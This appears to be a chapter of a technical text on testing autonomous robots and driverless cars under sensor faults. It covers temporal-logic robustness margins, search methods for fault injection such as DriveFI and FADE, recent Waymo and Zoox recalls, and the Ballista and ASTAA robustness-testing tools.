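Leaving out the time limit is another easy mistake. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) points out that FRET defaults to "eventually" when the timing field is empty. A robot that drove for an hour without usable sensor input before stopping would then still meet a requirement to stop.

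### Margins from signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. Engineers can use it to check whether each run meets a requirement and to calculate the run's robustness margin from the parts of that requirement.

| Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
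| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A, during an interval | the lowest margin of A in that interval |
| at some point A, during an interval | the highest margin of A in that interval |

If d is the robot's distance from the obstacle, the requirement to stay at least 0.3 metres away for a run of T seconds is

G[0,T] (d ≥ 0.3),

where G means "always". The margin is the smallest value of d − 0.3 during the run. The requirement to stop after losing the rangefinder is

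G (stale ⇒ F[0,1] (v ≤ 0.01)),

where "stale" is true once 0.2 seconds have passed without a new reading, F means "at some point", and v is the speed in metres per second. "If A then B" has the same margin as "not A, or B".

A true-or-false signal such as "stale" has no natural distance from a limit, so testers can give it a very large positive or negative value. If the rangefinder never fails during a run, the requirement then holds trivially by an enormous margin, which looks like an excellent result. Testers therefore have to log whether a failure occurred and exclude the runs without one.

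Combining margins measured in different units can also give misleading results. Suppose a drone must stay 0.3 metres from obstacles and tilt by less than 20 degrees, and a run has margins of 0.1 metres and 3 degrees. The drone came closer to breaking the tilt limit, with 15% of that limit to spare compared with 33% for distance, even though 0.1 is the smaller number. Dividing each margin by its limit before comparing them solves this problem.

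The wording of the inequality also affects whether a test can warn of a failure before it happens. Farrell and colleagues describe a requirement that the position of a vehicle grasping spent rocket stages in orbit must never equal its target's position. A gap of one millimetre meets this requirement, and because a distance is never below zero, the margin can't become negative. Requiring a minimum distance would give a warning before contact.

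### A worked example with frozen readings

Suppose the warehouse robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² once the measured distance reaches 1.0 metre, and must stop at least 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Its braking distance is v²/2a = 0.5 metres, so with correct readings it stops 0.5 metres away, which leaves a margin of 0.2 metres.

If the reading freezes for t seconds just before it would have reached 1.0 metre, the robot travels another t metres before it brakes. Ignoring other delays, the margin is then 0.2 − t metres. At ten readings a second, each frozen reading reduces the margin by 0.1 metres.

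| Frozen readings | True distance when braking starts (m) | Final distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The robot passes with one frozen reading, has no margin left with two, and fails with three. Its stopping requirement sets a limit of 0.2 seconds because it could end up too close if it waited any longer before braking.

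For other speeds, the margin is 0.7 − vt − v²/2a. At 0.8 m/s the robot can tolerate four frozen readings with 0.06 metres to spare. At 1.2 m/s it fails by 0.02 metres even with a perfect sensor. A test at a single speed would therefore give little information about how many frozen readings the robot can handle.

"Ignoring other delays" leaves out the wait between readings. If a reading arrives at 1.01 metres, the robot doesn't brake until the next reading, at 0.91 metres. One frozen reading then leaves a margin of only 0.01 metres, and with two the robot fails by 0.09 metres. Testers should vary the starting position by a few centimetres so that the readings don't always fall exactly on the trigger.

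The specification also needs a requirement for progress, such as reaching the shelf within 60 seconds when all sensors work, because a robot that never moves would get the best margin.

### Comparing one run with another

Testers can check any run against a distance limit, but often nobody knows the exact right answer. For example, there may be no single correct steering angle for a foggy street. Testers can still change the input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. The rule that describes the expected change is called a metamorphic relation. If testers mirror a photograph of an empty corridor, the steering command should change sign. If they thicken the fog, the chosen speed should not rise.

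These relations need no labelled data, but an agent can satisfy them and still be useless. A network that always steers straight ahead passes the mirror test, because reversing the sign of a zero steering angle leaves it at zero. One that drives at full speed in any weather passes the fog test. A relation can also be false for some inputs. Mirroring a street scene puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road, so a good driving policy may have reason not to mirror its action.

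A differential oracle compares two runs or two systems. To measure a fault's effect, testers run the same scenario twice with the same starting point and random seeds, but inject the fault into only one run, as FADE does. If only the faulted run ends in a crash, the fault is the likely cause.

This comparison misses any mistake that occurs in both runs. Testers may also blame the fault for a difference that would have appeared anyway, because small timing variations in a simulator can lead to different paths. Repeating the clean run shows how large such differences normally are. Counting every change as a failure would also penalise a blind robot for stopping. It is safer to attribute a failure to the fault only when the clean run meets the written requirement and the faulted run breaks it.

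### Comparing the agent with a planner

Sometimes an agent fails because the task was impossible, such as when a pallet blocks every route to the shelf a robot has to reach. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for separating such cases from the agent's own mistakes.

AIProbe starts with a list of simulator settings a tester can change, such as grid size and the number of obstacles. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each setting's range into equal bins and draws values from every bin, so that the tests cover the whole range. It chooses start and goal positions in a similar way.

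A planner then looks for any safe sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model. It estimates how many steps the task needs, tries sequences of about that length in the simulator, and backtracks when one leads to an unsafe state. AIProbe records an agent error if the planner finds a plan but the agent fails, and an environment error if the planner finds that no plan exists.

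Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks per random seed in each of several simulated domains. They tested a standard agent and deliberately flawed versions of it, including one that lacked an important observation. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Domain | Solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Standard agent's errors | Missing observation | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
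| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | distance to the other aircraft | 120 |
| Cooperative navigation (three agents) | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | positions of the other agents | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird (a video game) | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | heights of the pipes | 833 |
| Lava (crossing a grid) | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | whether a tile is lava | 2,138 |

The Lava result is the best argument for the method. The standard agent failed about 6,815 tasks, all of them impossible according to the planner, and solved all the others. A tester who only counted failures would have called the agent terrible.

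The same result casts doubt on failure counts as a way to compare testing tools. In four of five domains, AIProbe found more distinct failures than MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, two earlier tools that repeatedly mutate test cases. In the fifth, Lava, CureFuzz found about 214,000 distinct failures, compared with AIProbe's 6,800. But CureFuzz ran many more tests, and without a planner, nobody knows how many of its failures involved a solvable task.

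The ACAS Xu figures need more caution. Mehta and colleagues give the standard agent's failures as 54, 263 and 483 in different tables. The lowest figure is supposed to include every failure, so it can't be smaller than the number of agent errors. The agent without the distance reading also made fewer errors than the standard one. The researchers attribute this to the defective agents flying faster and so avoiding collisions. If so, an agent with a serious defect can still have a lower failure count.

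In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, so the result covers less than a quarter of them. In a separate comparison with a 30-minute limit, it reported 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible, while a breadth-first search proved only 20 impossible and timed out on 8,569. The planner may have failed to find plans that exist for some of the 817. The method also needs a simulator that gives the same result every time. Mehta and colleagues could not use it to assign blame for a simulated walking robot because the physics engine was slightly random, and real robots are much less repeatable.

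AIProbe varies the surroundings and the task, not the sensor readings. The agents with missing observations lacked them by design, so their errors don't show what happens when a working sensor fails mid-run. Testers could adapt the method to sensor faults, but they would have to decide what the planner knows. When three distance readings are frozen, a planner that receives the true distance brakes on time, but the robot has only the frozen value. Blaming the robot for the difference would be unfair if it couldn't have noticed the fault. But if its wheel sensors show that it is moving, the unchanging distance is a clue, and failing to brake is the agent's error. For a fair comparison, the planner should get the same faulty readings as the agent, plus everything else the agent can measure.

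### Measuring predictability

Engineers also want to know how much a fault changes the agent's behaviour, even in runs that pass. Three measures are useful:

- **Change rate:** the share of decisions that differ from the decisions in the clean run.
- **Deviation:** the average or largest difference between the two commands, in units such as degrees of steering or m/s² of braking.
- **Time to safe state:** the time from the start of the fault until the agent reaches the safe state and stays there.

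Suppose the rangefinder freezes permanently just after a correct reading of 2.0 metres. One version of the robot ignores the problem. Another brakes when it receives the second repeated value, at a true distance of 1.8 metres. In the clean run, the robot would drive on for nine more readings and brake at the tenth.

| Measure | Ignores the freeze | Brakes at the second repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Changed decisions in the next nine | 0 | 8 |
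| Average deviation over those nine | 0 | 0.89 m/s² |
| Time to standstill from the first frozen reading | hits the obstacle after 1.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Margin | −0.3 m | 1.0 m |

During those nine decisions, the robot that is about to crash has a perfect score for change rate and deviation.

In a closed-loop test, later decisions in the runs with and without the fault respond to different scenes. To measure the fault's direct effect on decisions, testers should replay the same recorded situation with and without it. They should use closed-loop runs to measure the margin and the time to safe state, and report separately the share of runs that never reach that state, because an average over the successful runs would leave out the worst cases.

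Repeating the same fault with different random seeds shows how much the agent's response varies. A robot that always stops after 1.1 seconds is easier to plan around than one that takes anywhere from 0.5 to 3 seconds, even if both meet their time limit. Engineers can also count how often the agent reverses its decision within a run. A robot that brakes, accelerates and brakes again may keep its distance from the wall and still be dangerous to a person walking behind it.

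### Two recalls of driverless cars

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into a creek. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

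Waymo left the cause field of the filing blank, so the filing doesn't explain why the software behaved this way. The event is still useful for testing a specification. This run would have met a requirement to reduce speed after detecting flood water, but not a requirement to stop before the water's edge or take another route. A specification can permit slowing down, but slowing down isn't a safe state.

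Waymo first responded by restricting when and where its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter of that date, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). On 20 May, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta. An empty Waymo car stopped at a flooded road and was trapped in the water, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The National Weather Service had not yet issued a warning, and Waymo's own triggers had not yet taken effect.

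A passenger in another car told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the car got stuck three times and at one point drove into a flooded road at normal speed (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood without bad weather, such as one from a burst water main. A test suite should include that case, because a restriction based on weather data fails if the data arrive late or the hazard has nothing to do with weather.

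The requirement must also specify where to stop. A car that stops in rising water is in danger, but stopping short of the water can block the road. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A complete requirement for a robotaxi might be that it stops on dry ground, outside the traffic lane if possible, and that remote staff move it within a set number of minutes.

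The recall at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, involved detection as well as response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted with the cause field blank, describes how an empty Zoox car entered an active fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, which had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar event in its records. The company recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles and released an update on 15 July.

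NHTSA warns in *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) that such a failure can increase the risk of a crash or impede first responders. A week before the recall became public, the agency's top official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

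A requirement that begins "when the car detects heavy smoke" would not catch this defect. If the software misses the smoke, the condition never becomes true, and the run passes with the same meaningless margin as a run without a fault. The condition has to describe the car's actual surroundings, for example "when smoke reduces visibility below 40 metres". In a simulation, the tester knows the true visibility and can check the response whether or not the software detects the smoke.

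The 40 metres can come from the car's stopping distance. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 41 metres to stop. At 20 mph it needs about 12.5 metres. If smoke cuts visibility to 20 metres, only the slower car can stop in time for something it sees. Some of the test scenes should have no cones, because a car that recognises emergency scenes by their cones could pass every other test and still drive into a scene like the one on 20 June.

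## Searching for the faults that make the agent fail

A written requirement lets testers measure the margin by which each run passes or fails, but they still have to decide which faults to inject. The simplest method is to draw them at random. This wastes most of the runs, even for the warehouse robot that drives at 1 m/s, brakes when its rangefinder reads 1.0 metre and fails if it stops less than 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

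Suppose each run starts 20 metres from the obstacle and lasts 20 seconds, so that a fault can start at any of 200 readings. A fault lasts between one and five readings. Of the six basic fault types, a stuck value has no severity, and the other five get ten levels each, which makes 51 variants. With 50 warehouse layouts, the number of different tests is

200 × 5 × 51 × 50 = 2,550,000.

At 20 seconds each, they would take 590 days, and that covers only one fault per run on a single sensor.

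Nearly all of those runs would pass. For the stuck value alone, in one layout, there are 1,000 combinations of start and duration. The correct reading reaches 1.0 metre at step 190, counting from 0. A freeze delays the braking only if it covers that reading, and the robot fails only if the freeze also covers the next two. Six combinations do this: three frozen readings starting at step 190, four starting at 189 or 190, and five starting at 188, 189 or 190. A tester who drew combinations at random would need 167 runs on average to find one of the six, and would have a 55% chance of finding none in the first 100.

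### The search loop

Let θ stand for everything that defines a test: the fault type, sensor, start, duration, severity and scene. Let ρ(θ) be the robustness margin of the resulting run. The search problem is then to

minimise ρ(θ) over all θ in Θ,

where Θ is the set of faults that the testers consider possible. Any θ with ρ(θ) < 0 is a failure. Most search methods are variations on this loop:

```
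run each scene without a fault; drop scenes with a negative margin
candidates = some random faults
repeat until the time runs out:
    for each fault in candidates:
        run its scene with the fault and compute the margin
        if the margin is negative, save the fault as a failure
    keep the faults with the lowest margins
    candidates = new faults made by altering or combining those
```

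The margin can guide this loop only where it changes. In the frozen-reading example, 985 of the 1,000 combinations leave it at exactly 0.2 metres, so it gives the search no direction until the search tries one of the other 15, which takes 67 runs on average. The search then progresses quickly, because each reading added to the end of the freeze lowers the margin further.

A tester who knows how the robot brakes can do better without a search by starting faults only within the last two metres. That leaves 100 combinations, six of which fail, so random draws need about 17 runs to find one. A search can benefit similarly from a second measure, such as the distance to the obstacle when the fault starts.

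### Search methods and what they need

| Method | How it chooses the next fault | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-guided fuzzing | alters an earlier fault and keeps the new version if it caused new behaviour or a lower margin | a simulator and some feedback from each run |
| Evolutionary search | combines and alters the faults with the lowest margins | a simulator and a margin |
| Bayesian fault selection | predicts the effect of each fault with a probabilistic model of the system | the system's internal variables and how they depend on each other |
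| Adaptive stress testing | learns which disturbance to inject at each step | step-by-step control of the simulator and the probability of each disturbance |
| Surrogate model | tries the cases that a cheap approximate model predicts will fail | results of earlier tests on this agent or a similar one |

Fuzzing began as a way to crash ordinary programs with altered inputs. Fuzzers for these programs usually use code coverage, meaning which lines ran, as feedback. Coverage suits a state machine, because running a new line often means taking a new branch. A neural network typically runs the same code for every image, so coverage is little help, and testers of learned agents need other feedback, such as the margin.

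Evolutionary search breeds new tests from the most dangerous ones in a population. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used it to alter the manoeuvres of the traffic around a simulated self-driving car. A tester can search for sensor faults the same way by varying fault parameters instead of manoeuvres.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Here the program's actions are disturbances to the agent under test, and its score for a run is

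Σ log p(xₜ) − penalty,

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and p(xₜ) is its probability in normal operation. The penalty is zero if the agent fails. Otherwise, it grows with the margin that the agent had left. Suppose each rangefinder reading has an independent 1% chance of freezing. Three frozen readings in a row then contribute 3 × log 0.01 = −13.8 to the score, and five contribute −23.0. Both make the robot fail, but the program learns to prefer the shorter freeze because it is 10,000 times as likely. This ranking is only as good as the probabilities that the tester supplies.

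### Surrogates that adapt to the agent

A surrogate model saves the most time when each run is slow, as on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, where the simulated world has to keep pace with the real computer. The problem is that testers often train the surrogate on one agent and use it on another. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting the surrogate during the tests.

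Their method first trains a neural network on past tests of a stand-in agent. Given the starting state s of a scenario, the network outputs a probability of failure, f(s). Failures may make up fewer than one in a million of the past tests, so each training batch contains as many failures as successes. The method then chooses starting states for the real agent from the distribution

q(s) = ε p(s) + (1 − ε) p(s | f(s) > f_th),

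where p(s) is how often each state occurs naturally and f_th is a threshold. In other words, it draws a natural state with probability ε. The rest of the time, it keeps drawing until it gets a state that the network considers dangerous. After a fixed number of tests, it retrains the network briefly on the new results and continues. If the tester can afford only a few tests, the method corrects the weights with which it combines several models, which takes much less data than retraining a network.

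Yang and colleagues report that this method finds failures more efficiently across tasks and agents. They also note that q(s) covers every possible failure, because the method never stops drawing some natural states. That guarantee holds only in the long run. If the network wrongly rates a failure as safe, the method reaches it only through the natural draws. With ε = 0.1, finding such a failure that occurs once in 100,000 natural states would take a million tests on average, ten times as many as plain random testing. Retraining helps only if the failures already found resemble the one the network missed.

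The method searches over starting states s, not sensor faults. Testers could add a fault's type, start time and severity to s, but p(s) would then have to include how often each fault occurs, which few testers know.

### DriveFI and the fault list of 615 days

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented DriveFI, an early tool that chose faults by predicting their effects. It uses a measure called the safety potential,

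δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance that the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. In one of their examples, a car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 m/s when another car moves into its lane. The safety potential drops from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the car can no longer brake in time. With 20 metres in hand, the same fault would probably have done no harm.

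DriveFI finds such moments in four steps:

1. It runs the scenario without faults and records the variables that pass between the software's modules, such as the distance to an obstacle or the throttle command.
2. A Bayesian network, a model of how each variable depends probabilistically on others, learns from fault-free runs and from runs with random faults.
3. For each moment and each fault, DriveFI sets one variable to its faulty value, cuts the links that normally determine that variable, and computes the car's most likely speed and direction at the next step.
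4. From these it calculates the new stopping distance. If δ was positive and the prediction is zero or less, it marks the fault as critical and tests it in the simulator.

The researchers tried this on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They defined 41 faults, most of which set a variable to its highest or lowest value for a single camera frame. With 2,400 frames in a scenario, that makes 98,400 possible tests, which would take 615 days at nine minutes each. DriveFI needed less than four hours to select 561 critical faults in three scenarios, and about 54 hours more to simulate them. In 460 of these tests (82%), the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks had caused no such hazard.

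Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. But the 615 days cover only one scenario, while the four hours cover three and leave out the simulations. For all three scenarios, with simulations included, the comparison is 1,845 days against 58 hours, a speed-up of about 760 times. This figure still excludes the runs that produced the training data.

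The comparison with random injection (561 against none) is also less clear than it looks, because the two methods drew on different faults. The three scenarios contain 295,200 possible tests, at least 460 of them hazardous. If the 5,000 random injections had come from the same list, they should have hit about eight hazards. The random faults were evidently milder on average, and many were of another kind, including 2,400 runs that flipped bits in the graphics processor of a different driving system, made by Nvidia. DriveFI's selection saved time, but part of its advantage came from the faults it had to choose from. The random campaigns also covered single-frame faults and random values. When the researchers held a variable at a fixed extreme value for many frames, a few runs became hazardous without any targeted selection.

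In Apollo, the throttle command accounted for 24% of the critical faults, the input to the low-level controller for 18%, and the type of obstacle reported after sensor fusion for 15%. DriveFI never selected the camera's classification of objects, probably because the fusion step could correct it with LiDAR data. These results don't measure the effect of a dirty lens or a failing laser, since the faults were mostly in the outputs of software modules.

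Jha and colleagues suggest surgical robots as another use for their method. Testers would first have to write down the robot's safety limits and map how its modules depend on each other. An end-to-end policy has hardly any intermediate variables to map, so they would have to choose a method that needs only the inputs and the resulting behaviour.

### FADE and faulty cameras and LiDARs

The testing tool FADE searches for faults in the sensors themselves. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes its 16 fault models for cameras and eight for LiDAR, which range from a cracked lens to interference from another car's laser.

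FADE searches for faults with an evolutionary algorithm, treating each parameter of a fault, such as the length or angle of the rain streaks on a lens, as a gene. It starts with random versions of a fault and runs a car with each one in the same scenario as a fault-free car. It scores each version by how much closer in time the faulty car came to a collision than the fault-free one, and by how far the two paths diverged. It keeps versions that no other version beats on both measures, then exchanges genes between them or changes a gene at random. The search ends when the best four stay the same for three generations.

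Tian and colleagues tested only Apollo, in 100 simulated scenarios per fault, and repeated everything ten times. They counted a violation if the faulty car collided, blocked another road user, broke a speed limit, ran a red light or failed to reach its destination in time, and the fault-free car did none of these. They counted a scenario against a fault only if more than five versions of that fault caused violations in it, so the averages below appear to be numbers of scenarios out of 100.

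| Fault | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Most harmful type | 34.2 (broken lens) | 95.0 (sensor tilted) |
| Least harmful type | 0.2 (mist on the lens) | 51.0 (noise from internal circuits) |

According to the researchers, Apollo relies on LiDAR for distances and uses the camera mainly to identify objects. If the LiDAR is tilted, Apollo therefore misplaces every object and can't use the camera to correct the error. Some camera faults had narrower effects. For example, when a colour shift tinted the image red, Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red ones and stopped at the junction.

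The high LiDAR figures may include failures other than crashes, because FADE also records a violation when a car does not reach its destination. A car that recognised its LiDAR was faulty and pulled over would count as a violation, even though that is the safest possible response. Tian and colleagues do not break the totals down by type of violation, so it is unclear how many were collisions.

The totals also depend on how severe the search is allowed to make each fault. Rain on both sensors caused violations in 38.7 scenarios, while rain, snow or dirt on the LiDAR alone caused them in 85.8. Adding a second fault should not make the car so much safer, so the two tests probably differed in what covered the LiDAR or how heavily. The figures are good evidence that Apollo depends heavily on its LiDAR, but weak evidence that a tilted sensor is more dangerous than a dirty one.

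To find out whether the search helped, the researchers also tested random versions of each fault, using the same number of runs. Random testing found fewer violations and missed some harmful camera faults, but it identified all eight LiDAR faults as harmful. The search was therefore most useful where failures were rare. A tester who only wants to know which faults matter could start with a brief round of random tests, then use the search only on the faults that seem harmless.

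The team then tried five faults on a real car running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted the LiDAR, moved it, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. For each fault, they selected ten violations from the simulations and tried to reproduce them, using cardboard boxes in place of cars and pedestrians. They repeated this five times with new selections. On average, the violations recurred in 60% of cases with the lens covered, 62% with confetti, 82% with the LiDAR tilted, 80% with it moved and 92% with strong light.

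This is better support than most simulated results get. But the real-car runs covered only faults that had caused many violations in the simulator, so they can't show whether mist or a tilted camera is as harmless on the road as in the simulator. Tian and colleagues also don't describe any matching runs with clean sensors, which would have shown how many of the real car's failures had other causes.

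### Language models that propose faults

A search that starts from random faults takes many runs to find the first interesting one, so several groups now use language models to propose or filter the tests. LOFT, by You, Tang and colleagues, combines a language model with an evolutionary search for faults in driving systems, and is listed among the 2025 work in *Search-Based Software Engineering and AI Foundation Models* (2025). *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) uses a model to turn written safety requirements into tests with one sensor fault or several at once, and runs them on a hardware-in-the-loop system. *FaultGene* (2026) also generates tests for hardware-in-the-loop systems. For drones, *SaFliTe* (2026) uses a language model to rate how relevant each test case is to the aim of the test.

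If a language model were told that the warehouse robot brakes at 1.0 metre, it would probably suggest freezing the rangefinder just before that point, which would skip the flat part of the search. But a simple rule that starts faults only within the last two metres does nearly the same. A fair evaluation should therefore compare the language model with such a rule as well as with random starts, and allow each version the same number of runs.

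A language model can also base its suggestions only on the information the tester provides. If the robot is documented to brake at 1.0 metre but a bug makes it brake at 0.8, a search that relies on those suggestions will concentrate on the wrong readings. Keeping some random faults among the first candidates reduces that risk.

### Implausible faults

A search for the lowest margin tends to drive every parameter to its limit. This may lead to a fault that no sensor could produce, and developers will have little reason to fix it. The usual remedy is to restrict Θ. For quantities without a natural maximum, such as speed, Jha and colleagues only doubled or halved the value, because the driving system might have recognised a larger error as a fault. FADE combines faults only if they have a common cause. It also keeps the other road users within sensor range, on a road that the car uses, and at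 realistic speeds and accelerations.

FADE's rules for traffic do not make its faults realistic, though. Tian and colleagues ran the same search with their own fault models and with similar ones from an earlier benchmark. Their camera noise caused violations in an average of 33.3 scenarios, compared with 18.6 for the benchmark's noise. They take this as a sign that their models are more effective, but stronger noise would have had the same effect. Determining which version is more realistic would require measurements from real faulty cameras.

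Restrictions can also be too tight. A tester who had derived the limits for the Airbus A330 from its pre-2008 flight records would have had no reason to include two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Ranking faults by plausibility, as adaptive stress testing does with its probabilities, is safer than deleting the unlikely ones. Testers who use another method can search the plausible range first, then widen it and report the two sets of failures separately.

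### Duplicates and replay

Once a search finds one failure, it finds many similar ones. The 460 hazards DriveFI found occurred in only 68 camera frames, and those frames represent fewer than 68 separate problems. In one scenario, about 21 critical frames came from just two moments, when a pedestrian first entered the car's model of its surroundings and when the car began to brake.

Testers can remove duplicates by cutting each fault down to the shortest version that still makes the agent fail. All six freezes that make the warehouse robot fail include steps 190, 191 and 192. Once shortened, they become the same test, which shows which reading triggers the brakes.

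If trimming takes too many runs, testers can cluster failures that have a similar fault, scene and sequence of events. The number of clusters depends on how similar two failures must be to share one, so it is no more objective than the raw count. The clusters still help developers choose which examples to examine first.

Each example also has to be repeatable. Most driving simulators vary slightly from run to run, so a search that keeps the runs with the lowest margins also keeps runs that scored low by chance. Testers should replay every reported failure with several new random seeds. They should investigate a fault that causes a collision in 19 of 20 replays before one that causes a collision in only two, although the second may still reveal a real defect.

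Replaying a whole simulated drive is slow, so *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts tests for the planning module alone. These tests reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time and cut the time needed to do so by 44% to 78%. Like any test that feeds inputs directly to the planner, they don't test the perception software.

### Failure counts and failure rates

A search targets failures, so the share of its runs that fail is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail in use. DriveFI's 82% measures how often its predictions were right. It would be just as high for a car with only one dangerous moment in a year of driving, if DriveFI predicted that moment correctly.

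The search doesn't measure how often each fault occurs. The warehouse robot fails whenever the readings at steps 190, 191 and 192 are all frozen. If 1% of readings freeze independently of each other, that happens in one approach in a million. If 1% are still frozen overall but freezes come in bursts, so that a frozen reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or about one approach in 120. The search would find the same six failures in both cases. To estimate a failure probability, testers need data on real faults and a way to correct for the search's bias toward dangerous ones.

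## Testing the software between sensor and actuator

Conventional code surrounds every learned model on a car, drone or robot, and many machines have no learned model. Each part of this code can mishandle a bad reading in its own way.

| Part | Task | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | reads one sensor and publishes its data | publishes an old reading as a new one |
| Message parser | unpacks the data | uses a stated array size that doesn't match the contents |
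| Range check | rejects impossible values | lets through a value that isn't a number |
| Filter | smooths the readings | keeps a bad value in its memory |
| Voter | compares redundant sensors | rejects the only correct one |
| Fusion | combines different kinds of sensor | combines readings from different moments |
| Mode switch | selects, for example, normal flight or landing | selects the wrong mode for the situation |

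### Ballista and its dictionary of bad values

Testers can find many of these mistakes without knowing what the code is for. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) presented Ballista, a tool that calls a function with unusual arguments and checks only that it doesn't crash or hang. Ballista picks the arguments by data type. Its integers include 0, 1, −1 and the largest integer the computer can store, and its memory addresses include the null pointer, which points to nothing. The tool tries every combination, so a function with three arguments and ten values for each gets 1,000 tests.

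The dictionary also needs ordinary values. On several operating systems, the function that writes data to a file returns normally if the length is zero, whatever the other arguments are. Only a test that combines a null pointer with an ordinary length exposes the missing check on the pointer.

Kropp and colleagues used Ballista to test 233 functions on ten operating systems, with 190 test values for 20 data types. On each system, between 42% and 63% of the functions had robustness problems, and 10% to 23% of the tests failed. Because these were mature products, the results are good evidence that ordinary testing leaves such defects behind. But Ballista can't detect a function that returns a wrong answer without reporting an error, because it has no description of the right answer. In a robotic vehicle, a wrong answer that causes speeding near people can be more dangerous than a software crash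 that stops the vehicle.

### ASTAA and live messages

Calling one function at a time also works poorly on robots, whose modules run continuously and exchange messages. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues describe how their team at Carnegie Mellon University adapted Ballista. Their tool, ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), intercepts messages between modules, changes selected fields and passes the rest on unaltered. It works with several message systems, including the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for robot software.

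A test generator combines the robot's message definitions with a dictionary of exceptional values and produces rules such as:

```
for all rangefinder messages between 12.0 s and 12.1 s,
set the distance to "not a number"
```

The rest of the robot keeps running normally, so its control loop stays closed and the robot is in a realistic state when the bad value arrives. This matters because 74 of the 133 bugs that the team could classify this way appeared only with ordinary messages before or after the bad one. In one vehicle, the code compared the signed speed with the limit, so the vehicle could break the limit only in reverse, where a speed of −5 m/s, for example, counts as less than a limit of 3 m/s.

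ASTAA's safety check covers crashes and hangs, and testers can add invariants to it. These are rules that must hold whatever the input, such as "the robot does not move while the emergency stop is engaged".

### The defects ASTAA found

Over five years, the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and uncrewed land, sea and air vehicles. It then analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects.

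About 69% of the bugs caused a crash or a hang. That share is high partly because some of the systems had no written safety requirements, so the testers could look for little else. In one system that did have them, 64% of the bugs broke a requirement without causing a crash or a hang, so a tester who watched only for crashes would have missed them.

Most of the bugs were easy to trigger. The team classified 105 by the bad data they needed:

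| Bad data needed | Bugs |
|---|---|
| one bad value in one field | 61 |
| one message with several bad fields | 32 |
| repeated bad data | 12 |

The other fields often had to meet conditions too, sometimes 10 to 14 at once. Messages built from scratch would rarely meet them all, but real messages often do. The low count for repeated bad data may be partly due to the method, since any tool finds simple bugs more easily than ones that depend on a sequence.

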